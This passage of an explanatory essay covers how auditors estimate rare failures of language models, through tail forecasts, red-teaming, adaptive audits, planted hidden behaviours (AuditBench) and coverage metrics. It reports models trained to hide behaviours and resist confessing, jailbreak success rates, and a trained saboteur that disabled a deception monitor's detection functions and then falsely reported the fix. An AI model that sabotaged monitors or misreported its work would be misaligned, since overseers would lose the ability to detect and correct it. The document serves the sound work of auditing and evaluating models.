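Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with importance-sampling estimates of query risk. They randomly split 7,725 queries, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). With $F$ taken from the evaluation set, $1-F^n$ closely predicted the chance of meeting a query above various risk thresholds in the deployment set.

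This was a fairly easy test. The split assigned individual wordings at random, so nearly every request had some wordings in each set. The chance that all 25 wordings of a request landed in the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500. Angell and colleagues also read $F$ directly from the evaluation set without extending its tail, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large. The result supports the formula but provides little evidence that it works for new requests or for deployments thousands of times larger than the audit.

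Rewording a request can change the estimated risk enormously. Phi-4's estimated risk was five in a trillion for a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in a thousand for one asking for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender". The second estimate is 300 million times as high, though the first is too uncertain for the exact ratio to mean much.

Angell and colleagues also ran a simpler check that doesn't depend on importance weights. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 ordinary answers to the original and to whichever of 25 rewordings had the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Because the check used only the rewordings with the highest estimated risk, a typical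 rewording may be no riskier than the original.

Suppose a question has 25 equally common wordings, one with a 19% risk of failure and the rest with almost none. The average risk is 0.76%, but an auditor who tests one wording at random has a 96% chance of measuring almost zero. These errors average out over many questions, so testing one wording of each can still give a fair estimate of the failure rate if the auditor picks wordings as users would, but it can't show that any particular question is safe. A benchmark with one tidy wording per question doesn't sample users' wordings, and a worst-case forecast based on it covers only the riskiest tidy wording.

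### A rare kind of prompt

Now suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a separate kind that nearly always causes a failure. An audit of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts. The line may fit those scores perfectly and still miss the failures that a million prompts will almost certainly bring. For a kind that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, Schwarzer and Niekum give the chance that an audit of $m$ queries misses it and a deployment of $N$ includes it:

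$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right]$$

Another test of the method used 85,601 real prompts from WildChat that the dataset marks as toxic. The query risk was the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For each of the eleven models, forecasts from audits of 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. An audit of 44 prompts is very small, and one offensive word is a narrow failure, but nobody had designed these prompts to defeat the method.

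Forecasts of the longest answer and of the most toxic prompt in a set were instead too high on average, apparently because those scores approach a ceiling while the method extrapolates in a straight line. For offensive first words in one small model, the average forecast for a deployment ten times the size of the audit was too low with 1,000 audited prompts and too high with 25,000. An auditor therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

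If ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare kind, fitting the curve differently won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its highest risks fall closer to the line. In a game where prompts try to extract a password, this reduced the forecast's average squared error about 60-fold on passwords held out of training. But the retraining needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't protect against a kind nobody has collected.

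### When use differs from the audit

Jones and colleagues assume that audit and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in the password game by auditing only the mildest of five kinds of attack. The forecasts were then too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the typical error grew from under two orders of magnitude to nearly four.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures while their worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. In a deployment of a billion queries, this can happen if just two in every billion carry a much higher risk. Showing that audit prompts resemble real ones on average therefore doesn't show that their tails match.

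Estimates of average failure rates depend less on which inputs are audited than estimates of the worst case do. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, using conversations from an earlier model would by itself have made the estimated rates for GPT-5.4 wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. But those were rates of misbehaviour across all traffic, which a few unusual conversations barely affect.

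Some researchers avoid the question by testing models on an artificial population of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from another model's vocabulary and use multilevel splitting to estimate how often 12 models write extremely long answers and how often ten of them repeat themselves. The estimates differed substantially when a different model supplied the prompts. Eshra and colleagues offer them for comparing models under fixed conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

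### Repeated attempts and hidden triggers

Real queries aren't independent either. If the 10,000 queries from the first example, with $F=0.9999$, arrived as 400 groups of 25 near-copies with the same risk, the chance that any exceeds the threshold would fall from 63% to about 4%. But all 25 queries in a group would exceed it together, so the expected number would still be one. Near-copies also weaken the audit, because the ten highest scores could all come from rewordings of one request, and the line would describe that request rather than the population.

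Users who adapt are a bigger problem because they move towards the risky queries. Based on Angell and colleagues' estimates, someone who asked Phi-4 all 25 rewordings of the question about xenophobic attitudes would have at least a 19% chance of getting a harmful answer, instead of about one in a million. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. They suggest tracking the highest query risk in live traffic and updating the forecast, which would help with gradual changes.

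A small audit would not help predict failures caused by a trigger that the sample never contains, such as an odd string of characters that occurs in one prompt in a hundred million. An audit of 1,000 prompts would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it, and an auditor may be unable to infer it from the risks of all the other prompts. An auditor has to search for such a trigger deliberately to find it before users do.

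## What does a search for failures prove when it finds none?

A red team that gets a chatbot to recommend a fatal dose of a drug has disproved the claim that the chatbot never does so. If the team tries for a week and finds nothing, the claim may still be false, because a more skilled team, or the same team with more time, might have found a failure.

A successful search also gives a lower bound on the failure rate. If one prompt in 10,000 asks about a certain painkiller, and the chatbot gets 40% of those questions dangerously wrong, its failure rate is at least 4 in 100,000, even if it answers every other prompt safely. A random sample with no failures gives an upper bound on the rate, but a search that finds none gives no bound unless the auditor knows how likely the search was to succeed.

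In statistics, a search's *power* is the probability that it finds a flaw if one exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If the search would find the flaw 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing should reduce the 10% to about 1%. If it would find the flaw only 20% of the time, the 10% should fall only to about 8%.

### Attack success rates

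Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. This is different from a failure rate, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour, and report a 100% attack success rate for harmful requests and an 85% rate for made-up facts. Their models wrote the prompts to cause these failures, so the figures don't show how often users' prompts would cause them.

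*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate usually counts goals, such as getting help with a phishing website, and that an attacker may make many attempts at each. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success.

In a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, the first attack sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the second got a single answer. The researchers concluded that the first was more effective, based on success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, sending each of 160 requests 50 times at a setting that makes answers very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of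 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

The choice of requests also matters. One request in that set of 160 asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and a chatbot that answers it has arguably not failed. The judge can also distort comparisons between models, even if it is equally accurate on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each estimates their average success rates at 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

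### Security theatre, and what search is good for

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what to publish afterwards. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and only three produced public examples of the harmful outputs. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take longer to provoke may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a term for precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

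Their review also gives a good reason for red-teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Red-teaming is the only practical way to find failures set off by a very rare trigger. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to it as an "existence proof", used to produce examples of bad behaviour and not to measure it. Anthropic similarly presents the failures it provoked in staged tests of AI agents as early warning signs, not as real incidents.

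Anthropic notes that automatically optimised prompts can break a model but are unlikely to turn up in use in that exact form. Finding one 200-word prompt that fails therefore gives a floor of practically zero for the failure rate. Anthropic's "abstractive red-teaming" searches for whole categories of realistic queries that often lead to bad answers. An auditor can check how common such a category is in a log of real conversations to get a useful floor.

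### Betting against the system

Most searches are adaptive, meaning that the auditor looks at each result before choosing the next input and stops when satisfied. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for such searches. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every result, and stops once it falls below 5%, will eventually find a "significant" problem in a good system.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what an adaptive audit can establish. Their method tests whether the system does badly on any sizeable group of inputs. It doesn't estimate anything, unlike active testing, which corrects for its choice of inputs to estimate an average error.

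The auditor first sets a required accuracy $a$ and a minimum group size $\epsilon$. For a group of inputs $S$, let $\mu(S)$ be its share of the population and $V(S)$ the system's average accuracy on it. Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode more strictly than usual, as a group with $\mu(S)\ge\epsilon$ and $V(S)<a$. They then set up two hypotheses for the auditor to try to reject. The *model's null hypothesis* is that the system has no failure modes:

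$$V(S)\ge a\quad\text{for every } S \text{ with } \mu(S)\ge\epsilon$$

The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that the auditor's way of searching will reach a failure mode within a budget of $m$ rounds and keep choosing failing groups from then on. If $S_t$ is the group that the auditor examines in round $t$, this means that

$$\text{for some }\tau\le m,\quad V(S_t)<a\ \text{ for all } t\ge\tau$$

Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null shows that the system has passed this particular audit. Both nulls are false when a failure mode exists but the auditor's search doesn't settle on it, so a faulty system can pass the audit.

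To test the model's null, the auditor makes a series of imaginary bets, starting with a stake of 1. In each round, the auditor uses everything learned so far to pick a group, draws a random input from it and bets that the system will fail. If the auditor suspects that the group's true accuracy is $b$, a failure multiplies the stake by $(1-b)/(1-a)$ and a pass multiplies it by $b/a$.

With a required accuracy of 90% and a suspected accuracy of 60%, a failure multiplies the auditor's stake by 4 and a pass multiplies it by 2/3. If the system's accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value to at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis that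 the system is at least 90% accurate as soon as the stake reaches that level, and will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time. This limit holds however the auditor chooses the groups and whenever the auditor stops.

After four failures and six passes, the stake is $4^4\times(2/3)^6$, or about 22.5, which is enough to reject, but after three failures and seven passes it is only 3.7. In a group where the true accuracy is 60%, the auditor will need about ten inputs on average to reject.

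A group with 80% accuracy also falls short of the required 90%, but the stake will usually shrink there because the auditor has bet on a much higher failure rate. Zhou and colleagues improve on the simple version by estimating the suspected accuracy from the results so far and by dividing the stake among bets that start in different rounds. Otherwise, an auditor who needs time to find the weak spot would lose much of the stake in the early rounds. In the example, ten passes reduce the single stake to 0.017, and it then takes six failures in a row to raise it above 20.

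### What it takes to pass

The auditor tests their null by betting that the system will succeed. With a required accuracy of 90% and a suspected accuracy of 99%, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.1 and each failure divides it by ten. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 32 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 24 to the number of passes needed.

These bets can start only when round $m$ arrives. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better, because however promising the early results are, the auditor might be about to find a failing group. Suppose two audits have identical results before round $m$, but the auditor then finds a failing group and stays on it in the first audit, and never does in the second. Any test would declare an early pass equally often in both. If it wrongly passes the first audit early at most 5% of the time, it can also correctly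 pass the second early at most 5% of the time.

Another theorem gives the condition under which passing shows that the system has no failure modes. The auditor's search must be *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failing group exists, the accuracy of the groups the auditor picks eventually settles below $a$. The two null hypotheses then become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, because a consistent search settles on failing groups exactly when a failure mode exists.

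The condition assumes most of what an auditor wants to know. A search that keeps sampling at random while learning to predict the system's mistakes can satisfy it, but only in the long run. The theorem doesn't show how close an audit of 250 inputs comes to satisfying it. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system is robust when the auditor is weak, citing criticism of security theatre.

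Their experiments show how easily this can happen. The first used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated results in which the AI did badly in chemistry. In the most severe case, its accuracy was 25% to 40% in chemistry and at least 85%, the required level, in biology and physics. The adaptive auditor didn't know the subjects and had to learn from the text of the questions which ones the AI would get wrong. Among the betting tests paired with this auditor, the version with both improvements detected the fault most often. An auditor who knew the faulty group in advance needed only 15 to 25 questions to detect it.

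Weaker searches, such as one that sampled evenly across subjects and levels, often passed the faulty system. When the system had no fault, no method reported one, and the better searches needed more questions before passing it.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts details such as housing and drug use from clinical notes. Its answers agreed with human annotators' 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the required accuracy of 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories, and the best betting version again rejected the model's null hypothesis more often than any other method except an auditor given some of the weak categories in advance.

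These experiments defined a failure mode as a group making up at least $\epsilon = 5\%$ of inputs. Suppose a system always fails on 0.1% of its inputs and never on the rest. Its accuracy on the worst possible group of that size is 98%, so by this definition it has no failure modes. With a required accuracy of $a = 85\%$, a model could always fail on up to $\epsilon(1-a)$, or 0.75%, of inputs and still satisfy the null hypothesis that it has no failure modes. A random sample of 400 inputs without a failure gives the same bound. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would have to test groups as small as one in 150,000 inputs and be able to draw inputs from them.

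An auditor with no collection of real inputs has to write them or have a model generate them. Zhou and colleagues note that the conclusion then applies to the population as the writer or model represents it. A failure mode found this way may be rarer in real use than the minimum group size, and the audit will miss any failure mode that the written inputs don't cover.

### Searching models with known flaws

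Researchers can measure a search's power by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or making up citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Before this second step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, according to the accompanying *AuditBench* post. The more effective method reduced this to about 2%.

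The searcher was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model at length and then made up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and the researchers compared the effect of adding different tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
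| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the answer's first words, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools made no difference when the agent had to think of its own prompts, and helped only when another model generated a varied set and ran them all. Left to itself, the agent didn't use the raw-text tool at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

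One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic cannot see this, and the agent rarely found it when it could only chat with the model. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because the model had trained on such conversations. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

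Petri is an automated auditor that expands short instructions into long test conversations. It did slightly worse than plain chat overall, but was better or worse depending on the behavior. With Petri's summaries, the agent spotted a model's habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It spotted another model's habit of withholding information to protect animals in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for sabotage, and agents with access to its summaries spent much of their time following up on behavior that Petri had flagged as suspicious.

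Tools that read or change the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

If every run had an independent 22% chance of success, ten runs would find the behaviour 92% of the time. But 22% is an average over behaviours that the agent finds nearly every time and others that it hardly ever finds, and repeating the search does little to help find the second kind. Switching to a different searcher may help more. *BLOOM-WILT* describes an automated auditor that revises its strategy after each round and steers the tested model's word choices towards the target behaviour. This auditor outperformed a standard one in 30 of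 32 comparisons and changed the safety ranking of four models.

*AuditBench* probably overstates, in some respects, how well its agent would do in a real audit. The agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model. *AuditBench* also notes that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. However, a more capable model than Haiku 4.5 might well find more.

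### Catching a saboteur

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it from an audit, and added two harmless versions for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models without knowing which were which.

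The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for deception. The saboteur made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always picked out the sabotage when scoring individual conversations, but its overall summary and average scores for the other two saboteurs looked much like those for the harmless models. All five models misbehaved in minor, erratic ways, which made a few blatant cases hard to see in the summary and averages. If ten conversations out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only about 0.04. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading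 the conversations with the highest scores.

An average makes sense for a random sample, where it estimates a rate. But Petri's conversations are deliberately adversarial, and Treutlein and colleagues say the absolute scores are meaningless because they depend on the mix of prompts. Most of the information from a search comes from its worst few cases.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the audit would catch most saboteurs. It caught all three, but at 95% confidence the true catch rate could be as low as 37%. These saboteurs also acted openly. A model that did only slightly worse work than it could, or that behaved well whenever it recognised a test, would be much harder to catch. In one way the audit was harder than usual, because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood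 out on their average scores.

### Investigator agents

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train *investigator agents* to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in plain language. An agent gets a reward when its prompt works, but almost no prompts work for rare behaviours, so the agent has little to learn from. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that Transluce gets a smoother reward by sampling answers from a separate proposal model and calculating a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is, called the *propensity bound* (PRBO).

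A simple version of such a bound follows from the importance-sampling formula. Let $p$ again stand for the original model and $g$ for the proposal. If the proposal gives only failing answers, then

$$\ln q(x)\ \ge\ \sum_y g(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}$$

The right-hand side rises as a prompt makes failure more likely, even if the original model has not yet failed. Suppose half the proposal's answers have a weight of 1/1,000 and the other half 1/100,000. If the proposal covers every way of failing, the query risk is the average weight, about 1 in 2,000. The bound averages the logarithms of the weights instead and gives 1 in 10,000, about a fifth of the true risk.

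If the proposal distribution misses a failure mode, an importance-sampling estimate will be misleadingly low, but a lower bound will still be true. A lower bound therefore suits a search meant to show that the model can fail. A low bound is no evidence of safety, though, because the proposal may have missed failures.

According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, the agents found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. A larger search, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. One model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning grout, and another answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. An automated search will find cases where the judge is wrong as readily as cases where the model fails. An early version of the judge counted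 advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, so people had to review the results and tighten the definitions over several rounds.

Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The rates range from about 1% of answers to nearly all of them, but they apply only to the prompts the search found. Schwettmann says the method doesn't show how likely such situations are in real use. Transluce hopes to learn this from user data and simulated users. If prompts with a 1% rate made up one in ten million messages, they would add one failure per billion messages.

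## Does covering more kinds of input make an audit more complete?

An auditor who only follows promising leads can leave whole kinds of input untested. *Partition testing*, a method from software engineering, is more systematic. The tester divides all possible inputs into classes that don't overlap and runs one or more tests from each. For a chatbot, the classes might be topics, languages or combinations of the two, such as medical questions in Spanish.

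Testing one input per class is enough only under the *uniformity assumption*, which is that the inputs in a class either all pass or all fail. This assumption is often false for language models. Rewording a question can change the query risk enormously, as it did for Phi-4, and almost any sensible partition would put both wordings in the same class.

Narrower classes should be more uniform, but Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, show that perfectly uniform classes would be useless for testing. Their example is a program that labels triangles as equilateral, isosceles or scalene. Suppose a tester makes every class uniform by grouping triangles that have the same correct label and get the same label from the program. One class contains the equilateral triangles that the program labels correctly, and another contains any isosceles triangles that it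 wrongly labels equilateral. A single test from the second class would expose the fault, but the tester doesn't know whether that class contains any triangles. Showing that all such classes are empty amounts to proving the program correct.

In practice, testers therefore use rough classes and hope that the members are similar enough. (An explanation of how a model handles a class might give better grounds for that hope.)

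### Partition testing and random testing

Two books from the late 1970s disagreed about the alternative, drawing tests at random from all the inputs. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method and the other recommended it for a program's final tests, according to *Proportional Sampling Strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001). The disagreement led Duran and Ntafos to compare the two approaches in 1984.

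Let class $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of the population and have a failure rate of $R_i$, so that the overall rate is $R=\sum_i w_iR_i$. The chance that $n$ random tests find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-R)^n$$

If the tester instead runs $n_i$ tests in each class, the chance is

$$1-\prod_i (1-R_i)^{n_i}$$

Suppose an auditor has 100 tests and sorts a chatbot's prompts into ten topics. Everyday conversation makes up 99% of prompts, questions about drug doses make up 0.1%, and eight other topics share the remaining 0.9%. One bot gets half the dosing questions wrong, another fails on 1% of everyday prompts, and neither fails on anything else. The table gives the auditor's chance of finding at least one failure.

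| Allocation of the 100 tests | Failures only in dosing | Failures only in everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.9% | 63% |
| Ten per topic | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| One per topic, then the other 90 on everyday conversation | 50% | 60% |

Partitioning helps a lot with the first bot because the failures make up much of one small class. It hurts with the second bot because the auditor runs 90 tests on topics that contain no failures.

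Duran and Ntafos simulated many such cases and found, to most people's surprise, that partition testing was only slightly better than random testing on average. In their model, each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate near 100% and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. When Hamlet and Taylor reran it with 25 classes and one test in each, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66% of the time. They also varied the number of classes, the number of tests and the uniformity of the classes. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing, and making the classes more uniform barely changed the results.

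Partition testing did better when Hamlet and Taylor made the failing classes small, so that random tests seldom landed in them. They conclude that its advantage comes only from extra testing where failures are likely. A tester who suspects that an AI fails on dosing questions can use that suspicion to choose the classes. A list of topics drawn up for completeness doesn't show where failures are likely, and Hamlet and Taylor think this undermines most coverage-based methods. However, their simulations assumed an average failure rate of about 4%, which they admit is much too high for released software.

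Dividing up the inputs also takes time. In the case Duran and Ntafos examined, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes, so random testing would be better if defining the classes took longer than running seven more tests. For a language model, the time needed to judge the extra outputs may matter more than the cost of the extra prompts.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with a mathematical analysis. They showed that partition testing does at least as well as random testing if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and colleagues describe a more general condition, *proportional sampling*, in which each class gets tests in proportion to its size. The reason it works is that a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. With $n_i=nw_i$,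 the chance of finding nothing is

$$\left[\prod_i(1-R_i)^{w_i}\right]^n\le\left[\sum_i w_i(1-R_i)\right]^n=(1-R)^n$$

Proportional sampling is also the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. But in the chatbot example it would give dosing questions a tenth of a test, which in practice means none. When the numbers don't divide evenly, Chen and colleagues suggest running one test per class, then adding each further test to the class with the lowest sampling rate. The last row of the table uses this rule, which does fairly well with both bots. In a study of programs with planted errors, proportional sampling with equal-sized classes was about 7.5% more effective than random testing on average and 27% more effective at best.

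Later statisticians thought the early comparisons had been unfair to partition testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) calls some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency incorrect. Gutjahr (1999) argues that treating failure rates as known in advance systematically favours random testing. Suppose one class makes up 99% of inputs and another 1%, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing on every input. One test in each class has a 19% chance of finding a failure. Two random tests have only about a 10% chance, because both will nearly always come from the large class, where the second test adds no information. The best argument for covering many kinds of input seems to be that, when similar inputs pass or fail together and nobody knows which kinds are faulty, a test of a new kind gives more information than another test of a familiar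 one.

That argument is about finding failures. If ten tests in each of the ten topics all pass, everyday conversation has been tested only ten times, and its failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A hundred random tests without a failure would bound the whole population's failure rate at 3%. Weighting the topics by size, as in stratified estimation, can't make up for having so few tests of everyday conversation. If the tests are instead divided among the topics in proportion to their size and none fail, the bound is at least as good as a random sample's.

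Making a separate claim about every class takes even more tests. To show that each of 20 classes has a failure rate below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure in each class, or 60,000 in all, and roughly twice as many to have 95% confidence in all 20 claims at once. Hamlet and Taylor call this "divide and founder". They still consider partition testing essential for finding faults, and the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

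### Coverage inside the network

Programmers often classify inputs by the code they run, and measure coverage as the share of the code that at least one test runs. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017) called *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. Later versions count the ranges of activation that the tests reach, or the combinations of neurons that are most active together.

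In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage, to see whether they would expose more faults. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's predictions towards particular classes. A strange input can easily activate a neuron that no earlier test activated, but its strangeness may have nothing to do with any fault that matters.

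For language models, the simplest version has hardly any room to improve. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, found that their basic sets of harmful prompts already activated 99% to 100% of the neurons. They therefore measure coverage of a small number of internal directions that they associate with safety. The method has three steps:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts, the *calibration set*, through the model and record its activations in four middle layers.
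2. In each layer, use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept. Among those they inspected, one seemed to correspond to violence and weapons and another to self-harm.
3. Score every test prompt on each direction and calculate how much of the resulting space the tests reach.

The score of prompt $x$ on direction $v_j$ is

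$$f_j(x)=v_j^{T}\left(h(x)-\mu_0\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation on the prompt and $\mu_0$ is the average activation on the calibration set. Six criteria turn these scores into coverage. Three look at directions one at a time. They measure the share of directions on which some prompt scores above a threshold, the share that are among some prompt's two strongest, and the share of ten intensity levels that the tests reach on each direction. The other three look at combinations. They count the pairs of directions that are active together in a prompt, the clusters of calibration prompts that the tests visit, and the clusters in which some test lies far from the centre.

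To check the criteria, Wei and colleagues started with a plain set of harmful prompts and added one of four kinds: more harmful prompts, paraphrases of the originals, harmless prompts, or known jailbreaks. Under a good criterion, coverage should rise most for jailbreaks and hardly at all for paraphrases and harmless prompts. The table gives the average change in coverage for three models with about seven billion parameters each, on two collections of harmful requests.

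| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +11.0% | +8.8% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +6.7% | +7.8% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +2.7% | +21.6% | +43.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | +7.7% | +17.9% | +9.6% | +12.9% |

The neuron criteria rose most when harmless prompts were added, apparently because these differed most from the prompts already in the set. RACC rose little for harmless prompts, but its coverage was 52% higher for 100 prompts from ten categories of harm than for 100 from two. The neuron criteria hardly changed in that comparison.

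The evidence that RACC favours successful attacks is weaker. In Wei and colleagues' own figures for one model, Vicuna, ordinary harmful prompts raised coverage more than jailbreaks did in ten of the twelve combinations of criterion and collection at the standard settings. This contradicts their claim that jailbreaks consistently raised coverage more when they varied the method's settings on that model. One harmless question, about how the model protects user data from hackers, activated 276 pairs of directions at once and raised the pair criterion more than any other prompt in its set.

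Two practical tests come closer to what an auditor needs. In the first, half the candidate prompts were paraphrases or harmless, and Wei and colleagues ranked batches of candidates by how much coverage each would add. In the first half of RACC's SorryBench ranking, 70% of the prompts were neither paraphrases nor harmless. The neuron criteria reached only 25%, worse than the 50% or so expected from a random order. In the second test, 70% of the candidates were failed attacks. The first half of the ranking contained an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks with RACC, compared with 89 with the neuron criteria.

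So prompts that add coverage are somewhat more likely to be successful attacks, at least within a pool of attacks whose results the researchers already knew. That makes RACC a plausible way to decide what to test first. The finding doesn't show that a high-coverage test set leaves few failures undiscovered. To show that, researchers would have to build many test sets of equal size but different coverage, have developers fix what each set finds, and count the failures that remain.

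RACC may also do badly on unfamiliar failures. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm and then measured the coverage of sets of 100 prompts. Coverage was 25% lower for prompts from two other categories than for prompts from the calibrated ones. They reasonably take this as a sign that RACC measures specific concepts, but it also means that an auditor gets less credit for testing a kind of harm missing from the calibration set than for running another test of a kind already in it.

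### Estimating what remains unseen

Any measure of coverage starts from a list, whether of topics, neurons or directions, and can't show what the list leaves out. Statisticians have a way to estimate this from the sample itself. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next random draw belongs to a type not yet seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, and their estimate needs only the number of draws $n$ and the number of types seen exactly once, $N_1$:

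$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 1,000 runs include 12 types that appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new type is 1.2%.

We can see why this works by setting aside one of the 1,000 runs and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. The type is missing exactly when it appeared only once in the full sample. Repeating this for every run finds a missing type in 12 of the 1,000 checks. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that the average of the estimate from $n$ draws equals the average missing mass after $n-1$ draws.

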